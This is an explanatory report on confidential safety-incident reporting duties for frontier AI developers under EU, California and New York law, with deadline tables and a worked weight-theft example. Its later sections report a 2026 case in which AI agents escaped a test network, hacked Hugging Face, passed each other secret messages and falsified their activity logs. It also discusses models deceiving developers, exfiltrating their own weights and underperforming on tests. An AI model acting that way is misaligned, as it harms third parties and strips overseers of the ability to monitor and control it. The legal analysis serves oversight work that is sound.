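# Confidential reports on frontier AI safety to regulators in the European Union, California and New York

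## Who must report, and to which office

The companies that build the most capable AI models know far more about the models' dangers than any government does. Three laws require them to share some of that knowledge confidentially with a public authority: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. European reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI models. California reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From 1 January 2027, New York reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office).

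Under all three laws, companies report certain safety incidents. In California and New York, the largest companies also submit, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (an internal-use summary). In the EU, companies draw up technical documentation on the model, which the AI Office can demand. None of this material goes directly to the public. In the two states, developers must publish a separate set of documents on their own websites, and the authorities will eventually publish a yearly report with the companies' identities removed.

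### What developers publish and what they file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. It describes how they decide that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what they do then, how they protect the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how they manage risk from in-house use. Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report mainly gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety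 or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to Cal OES instead and are exempt from California's public records law. One argument for confidential reports is that a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which both state laws define as making the model available to a third party. A company could use a new model in its own laboratories for months, to write code or run experiments, without publishing anything about it. Its framework would describe in general terms how it manages such use, but only the internal-use summary would contain the findings of its assessments.

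The ideas behind the state model come largely from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no bill but offered lawmakers the principle "trust but verify". Under this principle, policy should draw on the knowledge of developers, who understand their technology best, but outsiders need a way to check their claims because developers also profit from it. Companies had disclosed little voluntarily. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about measures against those risks and 15% for openness about effects after release.

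Bommasani and colleagues leaned towards making the information public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a harm and governments have few people to look for it. But they wrote that commercially sensitive material can go to a government at little risk, provided that the government keeps it secure. A regulator can also take accident reports in confidence to encourage firms to make them, and their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. They did not expect confidentiality to solve the problem of under-reporting, since companies and practitioners in other fields under-report even when the law requires them to report.

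SB 53 follows much of this advice, and the California Legislature credits the working group in its findings. As the group proposed, developers must report incidents, members of the public may, and only a short list of events counts. Lawmakers justified the secrecy by saying that the filings might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The law adopts much less of the verifying half of the principle. Bommasani and colleagues wanted independent evaluators to test models under legal protection. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to use any, so Cal OES receives the developer's own account.

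### Which developers and models the laws cover

The California and New York laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to work on a model that began below it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so the duties can begin before the model is finished.

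A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group counts as large. An independent start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to report safety incidents and publish the basic transparency report. It does not need a framework or have to send internal-use summaries, and the penalties for failing to report do not apply to it.

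The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall within the European presumption and outside both state laws. The Act has no revenue test for this class. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

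Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect proxies for risk, because risk varies continuously and a threshold divides it into two categories. They defend computing power as a yardstick on practical grounds, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows early whether the law will apply. Test results come only after training, and real-world impact only after release. Lawmakers expected the numbers to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

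The laws also differ in geographic scope. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, while the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This hardly matters for the largest companies, because a model on general sale will be used in New York wherever its developer is based. The AI Act also covers providers outside Europe if they place a model on the EU market. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, but SB 53 has no such exemption.

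### Catastrophic risk

In both states the term "catastrophic risk" sets the outer limit of what a developer must tell the authorities. It fixes the subject of every internal-use summary, and two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on it. California and New York use the same definition: a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

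- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a loss of billions in a company's market value would not qualify by itself.

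The definition is narrow in ways that affect everything a developer files. It excludes damage that builds up over many separate incidents, however large the total. The words "foreseeable" and "material" also leave the developer some judgement. Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that they let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. That is sensible if companies would otherwise have to list far-fetched risks every quarter, but it also means that the company makes the first decision about what belongs in the summary.

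The EU's definition of "systemic risk" sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It therefore includes harms, such as large-scale discrimination, that neither California's nor New York's law would treat as catastrophic.

### Dates, offices and enforcers

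The EU duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she signed the final version, a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026. She had signed the first version on the condition that it be rewritten. She objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The December text would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model without safeguards against unreasonable risk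 of critical harm. The amendment removed that duty, adopted most of California's wording and moved the start to 1 January 2027. The December text was formally due to take effect on 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, but one lawyer told the Cybersecurity Law Report that he thought nobody in state government treated that date as real.

Under the December text, New York's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, an agency much like Cal OES, would have overseen the law. The amendment moved both oversight and the reports to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Borgia called the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can write rules, and the New York State Senate's text of the amendment allows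 it to consider new reporting and publication duties, including one to send frameworks to the office. Cal OES has no comparable power; SB 53 lets it make regulations only to designate federal rules that can stand in for California's incident reporting. The DFS office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, with more staff to follow.

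In California and New York, the Attorney General is responsible for suing over a missing report, but a different office receives the reports. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, the AI Office receives the reports, and the Commission, of which it is part, can impose fines.

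| Jurisdiction | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Model documentation | Receiving office | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of models with systemic risk | No separate filing | Technical documentation on request; a Model Report from companies that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
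| California (SB 53) | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Published on the developer's website; no private filing | Cal OES | Attorney General |
| New York (RAISE Act) | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Published on the developer's website; no private filing so far | DFS office | Attorney General; DFS office for the disclosure statement |

A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance.

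### New York's disclosure statement

New York requires large frontier developers to register, but California does not. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the DFS office, and have paid its share of the office's costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. The statement describes the company rather than its models. It lists every name under which the developer does business, the addresses of its principal office and each of its New York offices, and three people who will answer inquiries from the authorities.

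The statement must also identify the company's owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, the statement need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or any of the information changes materially.

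The payment is a levy that divides the full cost of administering the law, direct and indirect, among the large frontier developers in pro rata shares. The statute does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. SB 53 has no equivalent levy, and Cal OES must review reports without a dedicated source of income. This could matter because Bommasani and colleagues listed the continuing cost of staff to read and investigate reports among the main obstacles to any incident-reporting system.

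New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A state spokeswoman would not say how New York would pursue a company that failed to register, but the statute lets the DFS office charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing.

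New York's DFS office must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. California's SB 53 does not require anyone to publish a list of covered companies, so outsiders have to infer coverage from training estimates and revenue figures that companies may not release. New York's law does not require the office to publish the ownership information in the disclosure statement, but the clause that shields incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's freedom of information law does not mention that statement.

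## Reporting a safety incident: what counts and how fast

When something goes wrong with a frontier model, the developer is the first to judge whether the event meets each law's definition of a reportable incident, which authority to tell and by when. California and New York share a short definition that mostly covers events in which someone has already been harmed. The European definition covers many more kinds of harm, and companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to report thefts of model weights. A developer may therefore have to report an event to the EU's AI Office but to neither state or, less often, to the states but not the AI Office.

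### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in a database of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
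- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California and New York, weight theft and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A minor injury to one person is enough. If thieves copy the weights of a company's best model and nobody is hurt, neither state requires a report, even though the thieves can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. Neither law defines "loss of control".

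Property damage alone can be enough to require a report where a catastrophic risk has materialised, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The wording is less clear about smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using a model's expert help to make and release a pathogen that kills ten people but could have killed thousands. On one reading, the developer must report this because the risk was catastrophic and harm resulted. On another, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm passes the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. A cautious company would report such a case, though the text does not clearly require it.

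Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that requires no harm. California's legislators wrote in their findings that incident reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and only reports of deception are likely to reveal an emerging risk before it harms anyone.

Lawmakers in both states could have chosen broader wording. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a developer to report the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's list.

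SB 53 has a second, wider definition in its whistleblower protections. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, weight theft counts there if it causes damage to or loss of property, and the definition covers any foundation model, including those below 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore raise a theft that fits this definition but that the employer had no duty to report to Cal OES.

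### Serious incidents in the European Union

The AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
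- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers harm that an AI system causes by any route, so it can include accidents in ordinary use that the American laws do not cover. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, its provider might have to report the death in the EU as an indirect result of the system. Neither California nor New York would normally require a report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the harm was not on a catastrophic scale.

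In Europe, it is hard to know how bad the harm must be. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, which drew broad criticism from industry. The European Commission proposed definitions for some of them in draft guidance in September 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, serious harm to health would include a stay in hospital, temporary impairment and serious psychological conditions. A disruption of infrastructure would be serious if, for example, it posed an imminent threat to life.

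That guidance covers a separate duty, under Article 73, on providers of high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out that the guidance does not address general-purpose model providers' duty under Article 55. But both duties use the same defined term, so the draft is a reasonable clue to how the AI Office might interpret that term.

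The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds a category that Article 3(49) does not name, serious cybersecurity breaches, which count even if no one is injured. They include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which the Code's glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself.

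The Code probably requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. It sets a specific deadline for weight theft, which would have little purpose if theft counted only when it led to one of the harms in the Act, since those harms have their own deadlines. But a company could argue that a theft without such harm is not a serious incident, because the Code's glossary says that the Act's definition prevails over any competing reading of a term that Article 3 defines. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

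### Deadlines and what starts the clock

| Report to | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| DFS office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
| A suitable authority, such as the police (both states) | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
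| AI Office (Code) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| AI Office (Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| AI Office (Code) | Death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| AI Office (Code) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

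The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. Since the two states' definitions of an incident match, a company selling a model in both will in practice meet New York's deadline from January 2027. Either state could let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead.

The specific European deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code. Other providers must meet the Act's own standard, which is to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Signatories may miss a deadline "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not explain. The Code allows less time to report the theft of a model than to report a death. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that the authorities can still limit what thieves do with a model.

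After its first report on an incident, a signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company's own actions therefore determine when the 60 days begin, but it gains little by delaying because it must keep sending updates until then.

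In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, but neither statute requires it to. New York could change this by regulation, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the DFS office to consider requiring developers to report information from after an incident.

Under the 24-hour rule, a company reports to whichever authority suits the emergency, which may be a police force or a public safety agency rather than the office that normally receives reports. The rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt. If a company learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack, the literal text of these two laws would not require a warning until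 someone was hurt, though a sensible company would call the police anyway. The rule works better for incidents already under way, where more people may be hurt, and for a model caught deceiving its developer.

Telling the police may not satisfy the duty to file with Cal OES or the DFS office. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but neither specifies whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report or is required in addition to it, so filing both is safer.

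### What the report must contain

Developers file in California through a secure online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to and which members of the public can use as well. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
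- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York's law requires the same four fields, which a developer could complete in a page. The developer has to explain why the event meets the definition, but the statutes do not require it to say how many people were hurt, what caused the incident, or what it has done to prevent another. An official at Cal OES who wanted to know whether other companies' models had the same weakness would have to ask.

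The Code requires much more. A signatory's initial report must give, to the best of its knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
- the harm that resulted, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the material that shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
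- what, if anything, it recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do.

The final report must add a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that contributed to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect with the incident, such as data on near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company does not have to report a near miss on its own.

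A company that lacks some of the information at first must state in its report what is missing. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The European Commission published a template that follows these fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

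act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the template, suggested that it should also have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also drew attention to the Commission's statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it doubted whether this would hold in practice. The point matters to a company deciding how frankly to write, since a good root cause analysis is also a list of its own mistakes. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no similar assurance.

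### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer trained its newest model with more than 10^26 operations, sells it in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. At 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027 its security team discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. As far as anyone knows, the theft has hurt nobody.

In the EU, the Code gives the company five days, starting at once, to report a theft of model weights, so the AI Office must have a first report by Saturday 9 January. The Code does not mention any extension for weekends. In California and New York, the company has no deadline yet, because a theft without an injury is not a critical safety incident.

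At 15:00 on Tuesday 12 January, a factory owner calls the company. The thieves have used the model to break into the factory's control system, and a worker is in hospital with a crushed hand, so the theft has now resulted in bodily injury. If the call gives the company enough facts for a reasonable belief, the report to the DFS office is due 72 hours later, at 15:00 on Friday 15 January.

In California, the report is due on Wednesday 27 January, 15 days after the call. On a stricter reading, the 15 days run from the discovery of the theft and end on Tuesday 19 January. The later date fits the wording better, because until the company heard about the worker there was no critical safety incident for it to discover. The company can avoid the question by sending its New York report to Cal OES on the day it files in New York, since the required fields are identical.

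The thieves still have the model. If the company also learns during the call that another attack is imminent and could kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell a suitable authority by 15:00 on Wednesday 13 January.

The worker's injury may also need to be reported in Europe. A hospital stay would count as serious harm to health if the AI Office followed the Commission's draft guidance, and the Code would give the company 15 days to report it, until 27 January. If the company filed its first report on 9 January, its first four-weekly update is not due until 6 February. The Code does not specify whether a later injury from the same theft needs its own report or can wait for the update, so 27 January is the safer date. If the worker had died and the company had learned of the death in the same call, it would have had ten days to report it, until 22 January. If the company resolved the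 incident on 1 March, its final report would be due by 30 April.

| Report to | Company knows of an injury from the start (4 January, 09:00) | Company learns of the injury on 12 January, 15:00 | Nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 9 January | 9 January for the theft; 27 January for the injury | 9 January |
| DFS office | 7 January, 09:00 | 15 January, 15:00 | No report |
| Cal OES | 19 January | 27 January (19 January on the stricter reading) | No report |
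| Suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 5 January, 09:00 | 13 January, 15:00 | No report |

If nobody is hurt, the AI Office still receives its report by 9 January, followed by updates and a final report. California and New York are not entitled to any report, however valuable or dangerous the stolen model is. The company may tell them voluntarily, and it has its own reasons to report a burglary to the police, but neither state office can count on hearing about the theft during the days when a warning would be most useful.

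The answer might change if the model had copied its own weights out of the developer's systems. Evading the developer's control is one of the acts listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the statutes count intangible property as property. A developer that lost more than $1 billion of property through the escape could therefore have a reportable incident even if no one was injured. Neither statute specifies whether a copied file is "lost" when the company still has the original. A model that deceived its developer in order to escape might also meet the deception test, which requires neither injury nor loss.

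### Was it an evaluation?

Developers routinely test whether their models will lie to them or sabotage monitoring. The California and New York laws exclude from reportable incidents what a model does in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Otherwise, a developer that tested more thoroughly would have more incidents to report, which would be a reason to test less.

Read literally, the exclusion does not cover every deception that occurs during an evaluation. Suppose a developer is testing how well a model can hack, and the model falsifies its activity log to hide that it has left the test network. The exclusion would not apply, because the developer designed the evaluation to measure hacking rather than deception. A company could respond that a hacking test is meant to draw out dangerous behaviour in general, including attempts to hide it. This matters in practice because OpenAI's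 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

Deception outside an evaluation must still meet two other conditions to be reportable. The model must use deception against its developer, so tricking a customer or an outside website is not enough. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the laws do not say what to compare it with. A developer that has already concluded that its model sometimes hides what it is doing could argue that one more example shows no increase. A company could therefore report less as it learned more about a model's faults.

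The EU does not exclude evaluations, so real harm that a test causes outside the laboratory can be a serious incident. But deception alone is not on the EU's list. The Code's glossary defines deception broadly, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including deliberate underperformance by a model that has detected a test. Signatories use that definition when they assess a model's risks, but it does not create a duty to report. If a model falsified its logs during ordinary work in the laboratory and caused no breach or other harm, its developer might have to report this to California and New York but not to the AI Office.

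### Did the model cause the harm?

Under the state laws, weight theft counts as a safety incident only if it "results in" death or injury, and loss of control counts only if it is "causing" death or injury. A developer whose weights have been stolen has few ways to find out whether the theft has killed or injured anyone. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can search its records for the conversations that led to an injury, but it cannot see what thieves do with the model on their own computers. In the example, the company learned of the link only because the factory owner called.

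The stolen model may also have contributed little to the injury. For example, the thieves might have used it to write only part of the attack software, or could have carried out the attack with a free model. The state laws do not specify how large the model's contribution must be for the theft to "result in" injury. The definition of catastrophic risk is clearer because it requires a material contribution and excludes publicly available information. A developer could rely on that exclusion if a poisoner had used instructions that were also in a published manual. The EU definition has no such exclusion, so a poisoning that resulted indirectly from the model's instructions could still be reportable there.

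The Code also sets a lower standard of proof. A signatory must report when it establishes a causal link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". Investigating a suspected link may take weeks, and the first report is due before the investigation ends. Some reports will therefore turn out to be wrong, and the AI Office will have to spend time on harms that the model did not cause. The company can correct these reports in its four-weekly updates.

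### When does a company "discover" an incident?

California requires a company to report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer might see strange network traffic on Friday night, the security team might confirm a theft on Monday, and the legal department might decide a week later that the theft caused an injury in another country. A company that counted from the legal department's decision would gain time by deciding slowly.

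New York's wording closes most of that gap. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, so a company that has the facts cannot gain time by delaying its decision. It could still dispute when the facts became sufficient. The strange traffic the engineer saw on Friday would probably not be enough, while the factory owner's call very likely would be, especially if the company could match the attack software to its own model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to set up processes for identifying possible incidents and reporting them on time. To meet a 72-hour deadline, those processes have to run on nights and weekends.

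A company that doesn't look for incidents may never discover one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum for how hard they must look, and it doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a framework. The Code requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report incidents. A signatory that reviewed these sources properly might have read about the factory in the local news before the owner called, and its 15 days to report the injury would have begun once it realised that its model was involved.

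SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Its section on incident reporting has no such exception, so a company still misses the deadline if it doesn't report an injury because it sincerely but wrongly decided that its model had nothing to do with it.

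## Did the 2026 AI agent hacks have to be reported?

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. California has since proposed widening its definition of a reportable incident. New York's law had not yet taken effect at the time. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident, but the company told the European Commission about it anyway.

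### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and ran the test on an isolated network. The models worked as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because the answers to the test might be stored there. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

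In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

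Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta later disclosed a similar incident. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### Why California did not require a report

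Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither official discusses the four kinds of critical safety incident individually, though three of them are easy to apply.

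The hacks do not fit the category of weight theft, because the agents were reportedly looking for test answers, not the weights of a frontier model. No injuries have been reported.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer fit, because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has claimed that the attack on Hugging Face reached the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. Someone could argue that the risk was catastrophic even though the harm was not, because a worse intrusion into a site from which many companies download software might have cost billions. Cal OES evidently did not take that view.

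The attack also fell outside SB 53's loss-of-control category, which covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. Most people would expect the category to apply, because OpenAI's agents left the network that was supposed to contain them and attacked a company unconnected to the test.

Legislators made a late change to the California bill that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025. Weight theft and loss of control were probably among them, since both now require an injury.

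According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. It does not extend this encouragement to less harmful incidents, though a company is free to report those to Cal OES too.

### Did the agents' deception count?

The fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, does not require an injury. Falsifying an activity log clearly deceives the people who monitor a model. Leaving secret messages for other agents is a weaker example, because hiding a conversation from a developer is different from telling it something false.

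The exception for evaluations is harder to apply. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Read literally, however, the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception would not cover the falsified logs. OpenAI could reply that it removed the filters to see the worst its models would do. That reply is reasonable for what the agents did inside the test network, but much weaker for what they did on Hugging Face's servers, which were never part of the test.

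The other condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. One argument that it did is that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company, and some hid what they were doing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED that it was the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping in a way that harmed a third party. The argument against is that OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' versions would have had, and that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, so the intrusion was far less serious than one causing $1 billion in damage.

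The argument for reporting is therefore stronger than Snow suggested, but it depends on a judgement about risk that the law initially leaves to the developer. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings about the logs and the secret messages. The Cal OES spokesperson commented later, but only on cybersecurity incidents in general, and did not address deception.

If the deception was reportable, the 15 days would have begun when OpenAI discovered it. If OpenAI knew about the falsified logs by 21 July, it would have had to report by 5 August. If it learned of them only during the August investigation, the deadline would have been later. A cautious company would have filed anyway, since the form has only four required fields.

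OpenAI may have filed a report, but outsiders cannot check because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Neither Snow nor Cal OES can settle what the law means, because the Attorney General enforces it and a court would decide a dispute. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not failure to file an incident report.

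### The same facts in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act would have given the same result if it had been in force, because its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's. The attack caused no injury, so only the deception category could have required a report. The 72-hour deadline would have been much shorter than California's, so a company that found falsified logs on a Monday would have had until Thursday to decide whether they demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

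An incident can be serious under the EU's definition even if no one is injured. Serious harm to property might be enough, as might a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, provides a clearer basis for requiring a report. It counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. Even if this category covered only attacks on a company's own systems, as a company might argue, it would include OpenAI's incident, because OpenAI's agents also moved through its internal research network without permission on their way out. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so under the Code's five-day deadline a first report would have been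 due by 26 July.

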